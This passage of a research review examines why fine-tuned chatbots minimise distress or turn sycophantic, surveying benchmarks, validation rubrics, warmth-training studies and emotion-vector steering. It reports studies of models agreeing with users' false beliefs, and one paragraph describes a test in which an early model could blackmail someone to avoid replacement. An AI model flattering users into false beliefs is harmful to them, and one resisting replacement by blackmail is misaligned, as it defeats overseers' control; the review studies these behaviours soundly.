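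Raters do not always prefer the model's replies, either. Almajed and ALdayel's annotators found more relief in the model's replies to mild concerns but in the human replies to severe ones. Preference training cannot explain the result for Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had only been pretrained before Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned it. If Mistral already tended to minimise concerns, that tendency came from its pretraining text.

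Training on users' approval could still undermine a remedy. Seekers on TalkLife gave fewer likes to replies with strong explorations. Training a model on likes alone would therefore teach it to ask fewer questions, even though a question is often the only way to find out whether a reassurance fits.

### Which explanation has the most support

The best-supported explanation is that the models copied minimising language from their training examples. SFT's loss function rewards copying whether or not a reply helps, and the strong set very probably contains many generic reassurances. Copying would explain why both Llama and Mistral minimise, and why the rate is higher after strong training, if that difference is real.

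There is also good evidence that labels based on wording cannot screen out replies that do not fit the post. This explains how minimising got into the training data, but it would not make a model minimise if the examples were good. The next strongest explanation is a habit from before fine-tuning. Chat models clearly have one, but it usually includes validation, and fine-tuning has changed similar habits in other experiments. Raters' approval is the weakest explanation for this experiment, though it may matter more for commercial chatbots, which developers train heavily on human judgements.

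A fairly small experiment could separate the first and third of these causes, the examples and the habit. Annotators would label the strong set for minimising, and researchers would then train copies of one model on four versions of it:

- the full set
- the set without the minimising replies
- the set without an equal number of other replies, chosen at random
- the full set with each minimising reply rewritten to acknowledge the seeker's feeling

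All four copies and the untrained original would answer the same new posts, and people who did not know which model wrote each reply would label it. If the training examples cause the minimising, removing or rewriting the minimising replies should reduce it, while removing replies at random should not. If the model already had the habit, all four copies should minimise about as often as the original. With 400 labelled replies from each copy, the comparison would detect a difference of ten percentage points about four times in five. The test would best start with mild concerns, because annotators agree about them far more often.

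Repeating the experiment on Olmo3 7B would help test the role of preference training, because its weights are available from both before and after post-training. If only the post-trained version kept using minimising language after training on the rewritten replies, something in post-training would be responsible, and comparing the stages of post-training could show whether it was the preference training.

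The rewritten set is worth the extra work because removing bad examples may not be enough. De la Fuente and Conmy cite research by Engels and Nanda in which filtering SFT data for safety often failed to remove the unwanted behaviour. If minimising persisted after filtering, the original model's replies would help explain why. If that model seldom minimised before training but often did afterwards, the change must have come from replies the annotators had passed as harmless or from a side effect of the training.

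## What an emotionally fitting reply is, and how to measure it

Anyone who rewrites minimising replies for a training set needs to give the new replies affective alignment, which means that their emotional stance fits what the seeker's situation calls for. Warmth is not enough, because a warm reply such as "Everything will be fine" can still be minimising. The fit depends on the reply, the situation and the seeker's needs, so a change in any of them can turn a good reply into a bad one.

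In *EMPA*, for example, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots by having them talk to simulated seekers with detailed life stories. One seeker, Lin Xiaoyue, has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. "It's fine if you don't get in" might relieve a student whose parents are pushing too hard, but Lin's profile lists it as hurtful to her because she has staked her savings on getting in and fears that people think her goal doesn't matter.

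The term also has an older and quite different use. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024), affective alignment means how closely the emotions in a model's tweets match those in tweets by a group of people, such as liberals or conservatives:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \mathrm{JSD}(\hat{D}(t_i), D(t_i))\right)$$

Here $D(t_i)$ is the mix of emotions in people's tweets about topic $t_i$, and $\hat{D}(t_i)$ is the mix in the model's tweets. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It measures how closely the model resembles a group, not how well a reply fits one person's needs. A model that exactly matched the emotional tone of Reddit's commenters could still minimise people's problems as often as they do.

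### Six levels of validation

Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, distinguished six levels of validation. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots as companions, bases a ten-point scale on these levels.

Suppose someone writes, "I did my manager's job all winter, and then they promoted someone else. I shook his hand and congratulated him." The replies below are invented, and their scores are approximately what the scale gives each level.

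| Level | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Being present | 2 | "I'm listening. Go on." |
| Reflecting the emotion | 4 | "That sounds really disappointing." |
| Voicing what the seeker left unsaid | 5–6 | "I wonder if that handshake felt humiliating." |
| Relating the feeling to the person's situation | 7 | "You'd been doing the job for months, so of course you thought you had a good chance." |
| Relating it to what people generally feel | 8 | "Most people would be hurt if they'd done the work and someone else got the title." |
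| Speaking as an equal | 9–10 | "Ouch. After the winter you've had, you don't need to be gracious about it here." |

A higher-level reply is not always better. Someone who is mildly annoyed may need only "That sounds really disappointing", and the guess about humiliation could be wrong. The reply about what most people would feel is also close to the minimising "Everyone goes through this". *CompanionBench* scores such appeals to common humanity highly when they are done well, but lowers the score when they ignore what is particular to the person.

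Replies score lowest when they offer generic warmth, a silver lining too early ("but you've already come so far") or a comparison that begins with "at least". "At least you still have a job" would score about 1, even though it is true in this case.

### Seekers who need something else

Some distressed people want practical help more than validation. Someone might write, "The airline has just cancelled my flight to my father's funeral. How do I get to Leeds by ten tomorrow?" A fitting reply briefly offers condolences and then lists the trains. Several sentences about grief would delay the help this person asked for. *CompanionBench* usually deducts points for unrequested advice, but not when the seeker wants it. It also gives a low score to a chatbot that fails to help someone who asks how to cope.

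A seeker may also want a distraction. A woman waiting for biopsy results might write, "I can't think about this any more. Tell me something about octopuses." A fitting reply would tell her that octopuses have three hearts. That reply would get 0 on all three of EPITOME's scales. A reply asking how she is coping would score higher, even though it would bring back the subject she wants to escape.

A fitting reply is hardest to write when the feeling rests on a mistake. Suppose an employee writes, "My boss has put a meeting with no title in my calendar. I'm getting fired on Monday." The meeting is about a new project, but neither the employee nor the chatbot can know this yet. "They clearly want you out" would be sympathetic but wrong, and "You're imagining things" would dismiss a real fear. A better reply is, "A meeting with no title would worry a lot of people. Has anything else made you think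 you might lose your job?" This treats the fear as understandable without confirming or denying that the employee will be fired.

In this last case, what the seeker wants may differ from what would help. The employee might at first prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. So a measure of fit also depends on who judges the reply.

### Ways to measure fit

Researchers have measured the quality of support in several ways, each of which can miss a different kind of bad reply.

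| Measure | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording-based score | The text of the reply | "This will pass", written to a widow |
| Third-party rating | A bystander's reading of the post and reply | A need that the post doesn't mention |
| Seeker's preference | The seeker's own opinion of the reply | Welcome agreement with a mistaken belief |
| Expert rubric | Trained raters and written criteria | A fault that the criteria leave out |
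| Change over a conversation | The seeker's state before and after | Which of the replies made the difference |

Only the seeker can report whether a reply felt dismissive, so outside ratings can't fully replace the seeker's own. But the seeker's rating is a poor guide to whether the reply agreed with something false. A good evaluation would therefore combine seeker and outside ratings, and it would need a rubric that separates comforting the seeker from agreeing with them.

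### Comforting someone without endorsing their beliefs

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, wrote such a rubric with a clinical psychologist. It has nine items in three groups, and the examples here come from the rubric.

| Group | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating the emotion, calming, affirming the person's worth | "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed." |
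| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, questioning the blame | "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" |
| Endorse | Agreeing about motives or outcomes, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | "They clearly don't respect you." |

A rater first decides whether an item is present in a reply and, if so, grades it from 1 to 4.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. It answered each post three times, once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the replies. This table shows how much each role changed the scores compared with no role, in standard deviations.

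| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend agreed more with the seeker's view of events, while the therapist questioned it more. The friend's extra agreement consisted mostly of guesses, stated as facts, about other people's motives or how things would turn out. Such guesses appeared in 13 percentage points more of the friend's replies than the therapist's. The extra agreement was seldom heated. Replies also endorsed the seeker's view more when the seeker was venting than when the seeker was asking for advice.

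To see whether ordinary readers notice, Chi and colleagues asked 94 US adults to rate 90 of the replies, with about three people per reply. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the same replies. Of the instances of endorsement that both annotators found, only 60% were also found by most of the lay raters for that reply. The lay raters judged the replies about equally helpful across roles, with average scores of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no role, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers conclude that helpfulness ratings can fail to reveal replies that reinforce a distressing belief.

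This is a good reason to measure endorsement separately, but the evidence about readers is thin. The 60% is 18 of 30 instances, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught 67% of the reframing, so endorsement may be no harder to spot than reframing. The helpfulness ratings were similar, but the friend's and therapist's replies differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so the ratings might have been close even if readers disliked being agreed with. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without strong endorsement would test more directly whether readers dislike it.

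The raters read strangers' posts, so they were not users either, despite the paper's title. They had no stake in whether the seeker's boss or partner was to blame. An employee who is sure they will be fired might value agreement much more than a bystander would.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is not always a fault. Someone whose landlord has illegally kept their deposit deserves to hear that the landlord was wrong. The rubric also does not measure minimising. It counts emotional validation as present whenever a reply mentions the seeker's feelings, and gives a 0 to a reply that ignores them. Its example of the lowest grade above that, a 1, is "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal." A model could therefore raise its Soothe score slightly by telling people that they are overreacting.

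### Counting silver linings and empty encouragement

*CompanionBench* does penalise such faults. It trained a model on real users' messages to play a person seeking support, and had 28 chatbots each hold 500 conversations with it in English and 500 in Chinese. Other language models graded the chatbots on ten abilities, including validation, and flagged 18 kinds of fault. The benchmark deducts one point for unrequested advice, two each for empty encouragement and forced positivity, and three for promising too much.

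In the English conversations, the judge counted 3,709 cases of empty encouragement and 1,748 of forced positivity. Together they made up 84% of all two-point faults. In one case, a seeker is about to go to sleep and the chatbot adds, "you've got this, even if it doesn't feel like it right now".

Chatbots differed enormously in how often they made two-point faults.

| Model | Two-point faults in 500 conversations | Validation score (1–10) |
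|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 8.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 8.71 |
| GPT-4o | 642 | 6.18 |
| Doubao character model (older version) | 1,811 | 4.15 |

By this count, the best general-purpose models of mid-2026 rarely offered empty cheerfulness. They scored lowest on helping people regulate their emotions, with about 7.3 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All three role-play models in the test, including the Doubao model, ranked near the bottom, so a chatbot that convincingly plays a devoted companion may still give poor support.

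The counts are more useful for comparing models than as actual rates, because a language model produced them and nobody checked them against a counsellor's judgement. At least one of the faults it counted looks doubtful. A seeker had told a chatbot that its explanations weren't helping, and the chatbot replied that it was happy to "just sit here with you" without explaining anything away. The model judge flagged this as overpromising, the category that accounts for almost all of the three-point faults, though many people would find it a good answer.

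*CompanionBench* also measures how much the simulated seekers confide. Each has hidden thoughts in three layers and reveals the deeper ones only if the chatbot earns it. In the paper's example, a woman is terrified of her upcoming wedding. One chatbot calls this normal and tells her "you two are going to be so happy together", and she answers only "mm." Another sounds less warm but recognises that she is afraid of losing her say over her own life, and she begins to talk about that.

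Chatbots with better overall grades did not necessarily get seekers to confide more. Across the 28 models, grade and depth correlated at only 0.33 in English and 0.25 in Chinese. This supports measuring change over a conversation as well as grading the replies. But the researchers wrote the rules for when a seeker opens up, so the result shows which models behave as those rules require, and real people may respond differently. Depth is also the wrong goal for some seekers, such as the woman waiting for her biopsy results, who could have the conversation she wanted without confiding anything.

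### The same reply for different needs

If fit is a relation, the score of a reply should change when the seeker's needs change, even if every word stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *EMPA*. They describe what a seeker lacks with three numbers: for being understood, for having their feelings recognised, and for feeling able to act. These form a vector $P_t$, which starts out negative and moves towards zero as the seeker gets what they need. A language model judges how a reply affects each of the three, which gives a second vector $v_t$. The value of the reply is

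$$\Delta E_t = v_t \cdot v_t^*, \qquad v_t^* = \frac{-P_t}{\lVert P_t \rVert}$$

where $v_t^*$ points from the seeker's present state towards having every need met. A reply gets full credit for progress in that direction and little for progress on something the seeker hardly needs.

For example, a seeker with $P_t = (-3, -12, -4)$ mainly lacks recognition of their feelings. The length of this vector is 13. A reply that accurately recognises a stated emotion adds one point to the middle number, so $v_t = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\Delta E_t = 12/13$, or about 0.92. If the seeker mainly lacked understanding instead, with $P_t = (-12, -3, -4)$, the same reply would score 3/13, or about 0.23. A hollow stock phrase subtracts two points from the middle number, which would leave the seeker who needs recognition worse off, with $\Delta E_t \approx -1.85$. Repeating such phrases subtracts five points.

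The researchers rescored 251 replies that had scored above zero, changing only the description of what the seeker needed. The average score fell by 1.22 from 2.61, and 72.5% of the replies scored lower. The drop was uneven, with a median of only 0.17. Part of it may be due to chance, because replies chosen for their good scores tend to do a little worse when judged again. Scoring them a second time with the needs unchanged would have been a useful control.

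The test shows that the judge takes the seeker's needs into account when it has a description of them. A chatbot usually has only the post and must infer the needs from it, which is harder.

In another test, the researchers replaced 98 replies with showy ones full of platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. The average score fell by 4.36 but rose by 1.65 on a cruder measure. The paper's text describes that measure as the strength of a reply's effect regardless of direction, while a table describes it as a language model judging without a rubric. Either way, scoring replies by intensity can rank a hollow reply above a useful one.

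On 30 mostly difficult scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 107.2, where 100 means meeting the benchmark's standard. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.8, GPT-5.2 Pro 97.6, Llama 3.1 8B 14.3 and Qwen 3 8B 12.2. The last two are close in size to the Mistral model that Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned, so the gap supports their warning about studying only small models. Zhang and colleagues describe a middle group of models that rarely did harm but kept validating the seeker's feelings without helping the seeker get any further.

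### When to validate

Too much validation is itself a problem. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, divide validation into three tasks: identifying whether a reply validates, deciding whether validation is appropriate at that moment, and writing the validating reply. They combined EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv with Japanese versions of both. People labelled about 5,800 replies as validating or not, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the remaining replies.

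For the timing task, a model reads the conversation so far and predicts whether the supporter's next reply validates. Supporters' replies did so 36% of the time in the test data. Llama 3.1 8B identified 94% of these replies, but it predicted validation about 90% of the time. Only 38% of those predictions were correct, hardly better than the 36% it would have got by always predicting validation. GPT-4.1 Nano also predicted validation too often, though less so than Llama. The researchers' own model, MEGUMI, which combines a general language encoder with two trained to recognise emotions, identified 66% of the validating replies, and 51% of its predictions of validation were correct.

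The supporter's choice counts as correct in these figures. But many of the supporters were untrained crowdworkers, who may have missed chances to validate, so some of Llama's apparent mistakes could have been good suggestions.

Native speakers rated how validating the replies felt on a seven-point scale. Human replies averaged 5.71, GPT-4.1 Nano's 5.47 and Llama's 5.33. These small models could write a decent validating sentence but were poor at judging when to use it, so training on more validating sentences would address the smaller of their two problems.

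### Disagreement about what fits

People found the timing harder to judge as well. Pang and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether a reply was validating (0.75), but less on whether a validating reply should come next (0.45). This gap would be expected if validation is mostly visible in the wording while fit depends on things the reader has to guess. Chi and colleagues' two trained annotators also had low agreement on endorsement (kappa 0.40), and Almajed and ALdayel's annotators had the same difficulty with severe concerns.

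Low agreement between annotators limits what any training target can achieve. If two careful people often disagree about whether a reply fits, a model cannot satisfy both, and a higher score may only mean that it has learned one annotator's preferences. Using language models as judges does not remove the problem. Qwen's and Claude's ratings of endorsement agreed at 0.75, far better than those of the two trained annotators, but the two models may make similar mistakes.

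However, disagreement between annotators is also informative, and a model can learn to predict it. Suppose one annotator in ten finds "this will pass" minimising when said to a student before an exam, but five in ten do when the post mentions only "everything at home". A majority vote would force the second case into one label. A model trained to predict the share of annotators who object would learn that the sentence is safe in the first case and risky in the second, where asking what is happening at home would be better. Training it this way requires more than the two annotators per reply that Almajed and ALdayel used, because two people can only agree or split evenly.

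Predicting how annotators split would not show which of them are right about a particular seeker. They may disagree because they imagine different people behind the post or because they have different standards for comforting anyone. Researchers could separate these causes by having annotators label the same replies twice, the second time with a note from the seeker saying what he or she wanted. If agreement rose sharply, most of the disagreement would have come from missing information, which a chatbot can often get by asking.

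## Why training for warmth is not training for support

Warmth is easier to train than a fitting reply because readers can mostly judge warmth from the wording. But a warm reply can ignore what the seeker feels, or agree with something false. Suppose someone writes, "My cat died this morning. I gave her a bit of cheese last night, and it killed her." A bit of cheese is very unlikely to kill a cat, but the grief and guilt are real either way. These invented replies combine warmth, acknowledgement and agreement in different ways.

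| Reply | Warm? | Acknowledges the feeling? | Agrees with the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh, sweetheart, big hugs! You'll be fine!" | Yes | No | No |
| "You've lost her and you blame yourself." | No | Yes | No |
| "Yes, the cheese probably killed her." | No | No | Yes |
| "Oh, sweetheart, you must feel so guilty. If only you'd known about the cheese!" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm so sorry. You've lost her, and you're blaming yourself too. A bit of cheese is very unlikely to kill a cat. Had she seemed ill?" | Yes | Yes | No |

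"You'll be fine!" minimises the loss, even if the rest of the message is affectionate. Agreeing that the seeker is to blame because of the cheese would be cruel. If the seeker had blamed the vet instead, they would probably welcome agreement, and it could be just as wrong. The most supportive reply asks whether the cat had seemed ill, but a model trained on replies chosen for their warmth could just as easily learn to agree about the cheese.

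### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The rewrites were meant to be warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, but to keep the same meaning and facts. The conversations covered factual, creative and technical requests as well as advice, so the data was not mainly emotional.

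The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They scored a reply's warmth by how much more probability GPT-2, an older model, assigned to it after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also rated the trained models as warmer.

This score measures tone, which is a poor guide to empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* used the score to pick the more empathetic of two replies, and its picks matched those of human raters only 31% of the time. The picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, matched them 80% of the time.

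Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The questions came from four tests, covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and disinformation (part of a benchmark called MASK), and medicine (MedQA). The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models made more mistakes on all four, with average increases of 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

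The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

An example of a false belief is "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point gap, the gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. Sycophancy can therefore explain only part of the loss in accuracy, since more than half of the gap was present when the user had said nothing to agree with.

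### Warmth or fine-tuning in general?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks:

- **Cold replies.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations, this time with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models made between 3 points more and 13 points fewer errors than the originals.
- **General abilities.** On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
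- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Simply telling three of the original models to be warm also tended to increase errors, though by less and less consistently.

Training on the cold replies is the most important check, because it shows that training on these conversations need not make a model less accurate. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate than its warm one.

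The missing control is the same conversations with ChatGPT's original replies, made neither warmer nor colder. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* added it, using 15,870 conversations of the same kind and three models with about 8 billion weights each. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
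|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |

Ordinary replies did as much damage as warm ones, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between long chats and short test questions. Both papers could still be right. The cold-reply check used only models with at least 32 billion weights, and the one 8-billion-weight model in the Nature study was the one that lost general knowledge. Small models may get worse after almost any training of this kind, while larger ones get worse when the replies are warm. The Nature study also asked for free-text answers, while the later one used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA. Training the larger models on the original replies would help settle the matter.

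The later paper also has evidence against uniform warmth. A second experiment used two versions of training data that was closer to the test questions. One version used warm replies throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task and was firm, for instance, with users who were seeking agreement. On a 125-question test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of the three models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower. Chance could explain the 7-point difference, but not the other two. The firm replies probably differed in content as well as tone, so tone may not be the whole cause.

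### Accuracy is not comfort

Neither paper counted replies that minimise a person's feelings, and the Nature study did not measure how well its models comforted people. A model may console a widow well even if it gets the capital of France wrong, and an accurate model may minimise her grief by telling her that most people recover. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models also side with users too often when giving personal advice, but their main results concern facts.

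Their method does suggest why warmth training might leave minimising in place. GPT-4o had to preserve the content of each reply, so it would probably turn "Try drinking more water and walking daily" into a friendlier version of the same advice. It might add a line about how hard burnout is, which would help, but it had no instruction to reconsider whether the advice suited the person.

Even without warmth training, models change their answers when they know that a user is upset. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) separated a reply's tone from its stance, meaning its verdict on what the person did or thinks. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Each model judged every post five times as somebody else's story, and the majority verdict counted. It also replied to each post once as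 a message from the user.

In the paper's example, a juror recognises the defendant as an unpleasant acquaintance from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model's response called this highly unethical when the story was about a stranger. When the juror was the user, the response was gentler and suggested that it might have been better to speak up. When the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad lately, the response described the juror's satisfaction as understandable.

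Depending on the model, between 28% and 46% of the critical verdicts disappeared when the model addressed the user. Describing the user as lonely raised that share by 12.9 points on average, and describing them as distressed raised it by 10.3. But mentioning joy also raised it by 7.8 points, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning any feeling.

The researchers also tested 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. When the user was sad, lonely, angry or distressed, the models mostly moved towards taking no position, and rarely from disagreement to full agreement. A test that counts only agreement would miss this. Taking no position may be right for someone who wants to vent, but the people who wrote the first set of posts had asked for a verdict.

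A model can also respond to the user's feelings instead of answering the question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* put emotional remarks before or after medical questions, and the accuracy of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis services and left the medical question unanswered.

### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Li and colleagues suggest separating empathic tone from stance during training. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar to keep warm models from going along with harmful requests. They argue that the problem comes from ordinary training conversations, not from warmth itself. In those conversations, the user is pleasant and the assistant is warm and does what the user wants, so a model learns warmth and compliance together.

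To break this link, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages as well as the replies. The users became disagreeable (sceptical, blunt and hard to sway), while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. The examples contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on these conversations and compared them with models trained on ordinary warm rewrites from the same source.

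When the training data included disagreeable users, all four models complied with fewer harmful requests than before training. They also did better than the ordinary warm models in most comparisons, but only three of the eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 mental health conversations, the models trained on the new data did better in all eight cases, and five of the differences were significant.

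Rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but raised the warmth scores of just two of the four. Rewriting the assistant's replies as well made all four warmer than they were originally. But for Llama and Mistral, the gain in warmth was only about half what ordinary warm training produced, so some of their extra safety may have come from being less warm.

Another problem is that the study judged safety from stock phrases, which has the same weakness as judging support from them. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry", but warm models may use these phrases for other reasons. In the paper's example of a safe reply, the model apologises, says it is not sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain. This is safer than complying, but it is hardly a refusal.

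The two warmth studies differ in their results on refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang write that warmth training weakens safety, but their results are mixed. Ordinary warmth training made two of their four models less safe on one test and one of the four less safe on the other test. They used generally smaller models and a learning rate 20 times higher than Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so heavier training may explain some of the difference.

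Emotional data also had mixed effects. Cheung and Yang trained the same four models on 1,431 examples from each of several datasets. Training on EmpatheticDialogues made three of the models comply with more harmful requests, and one model's compliance rate rose from 40% to 75%. Training on ESConv, whose supporters were trained, raised the rate for two models and lowered it for the other two.

Cheung and Yang did not test sycophancy or whether the models accept a user's false beliefs, so their method may not prevent the losses in the Nature study. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. But the idea also applies to support. The data would need seekers who are upset and mistaken instead of disagreeable users, with replies like the one asking whether the cat had seemed ill. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that models could learn from warm but honest disagreement,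 such as a skilled therapist's. Some of the seekers in the data would have to be right, or the model might learn to contradict everyone who is upset.

### Can a model be warm without agreeing?

Training of this kind depends on whether warmth and agreement can vary separately inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. For each emotion $e$, they calculated a vector:

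$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity during the stories about emotion $e$, and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They could then strengthen an emotion concept by adding some of its vector to the model's activity as it worked, or weaken it by subtracting some. This technique, called steering, changes how the model behaves, but the results do not show that the model feels anything.

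The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that researchers found that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors led the model to agree with inaccurate statements. According to *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suppressing the positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. If a user wrongly believed that cheese had killed their cat, a model steered toward these emotions might agree, while one steered away from them might correct the user without sympathy.

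Weakening "calm" could have worse side effects. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Strengthening "calm" made blackmail less common, while weakening it produced some especially extreme responses.

So turning warmth up or down does not seem a good way to control agreement. But the same study shows that a model can be warm without agreeing. The researchers gave the model eight messages whose writers' emotions differed from those a good reply would express, and the "loving" vector rose just before every reply. One user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and another was ignoring chest pains. The model began by voicing concern about the investment, and it told the second user that it had to be direct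 about the pains. In both cases, it disagreed with the user while the vector was elevated. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a large, extensively trained model, and a small one fine-tuned on forum replies may not have learned to do this.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looked for separate directions for three behaviours: agreeing with something false, agreeing with something true, and praising the user. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, at about 0.99, but by the middle layers their similarity was below 0.2. Praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout, and the pattern was similar in other models. A model could therefore plausibly learn to praise less without agreeing less, or the reverse. But praise is only one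 part of warmth, and someone grieving for a cat doesn't need it.

The angle between two directions in a model may also show little about how it behaves. Cheung and Yang measured the similarity between the directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.03 after either kind of warm training, but one version was safer than the other, so something other than the angle must explain the difference.

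### How companion chatbots reply to vulnerable users

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell warmth, acknowledgement and agreement apart in about 47,000 messages between people and three chatbots. Users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika donated some of the conversations. The others came from a study in which 110 people chatted weekly for four weeks with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model.

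A language model gave each chatbot message one of seven labels. Three of the labels closely match the columns in the table about the cat.

| Label | Definition | Share of chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relational caring | Promises to be there, or presents the chatbot as part of the user's life | 6.3% |
| Emotional validation | Affirms the feeling and does nothing else | 10.6% |
| Belief agreement | Endorses what the user believes or claims | 1.9% |

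The shares include small talk and role-play, which made up much of the material. The shares also understate how often the chatbots validated feelings, because a message that validated and then asked a question counted only as a question.

The figure for agreement is probably too low as well. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges themselves, and the model had identified only 31% of the agreement that one of them found and 46% of what the other found. It had often labelled the agreement it missed as validation.

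When users described distress with no outside cause, such as a general feeling of hopelessness, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Replika (by 30 percentage points) or Character.AI (by 25). Replika most often asked a question. The chatbots had different users in different settings, so the comparison does not show how they would answer the same person.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions about this kind of distress, by about 8 percentage points a week. It sent more messages that set limits, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere, but few of the additional messages challenged what the user had said. Most set limits or suggested other sources of help. The users described distress about as often in the last week as in the first, so the frequency of these descriptions does not explain the trend.

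A single label cannot fully describe a reply that comforts someone and also confirms a false belief. Separate yes-or-no labels for warmth, acknowledgement and agreement would record all three, and a fourth for minimising would identify replies such as "Oh, sweetheart, big hugs! You'll be fine!"

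## Training on rejected replies, support strategies and reasoning

Labels that mark minimising replies could also be used in training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only replies to imitate, so the model learns to imitate a minimising reply like any other. Researchers have tried giving models examples of bad replies to avoid, and having them choose a support strategy or reason about the seeker's situation before they write.

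### Preferred and rejected replies

In an invented example, someone writes, "My best friend moved to Canada last week, and I've eaten lunch alone every day since." Of two possible replies, the rejected one plays down their distress.

- **Preferred:** "Lunch must feel very quiet now. Is it mostly her you miss, or is there nobody else there you can talk to?"
- **Rejected:** "You'll make new friends in no time! And you can always video call."

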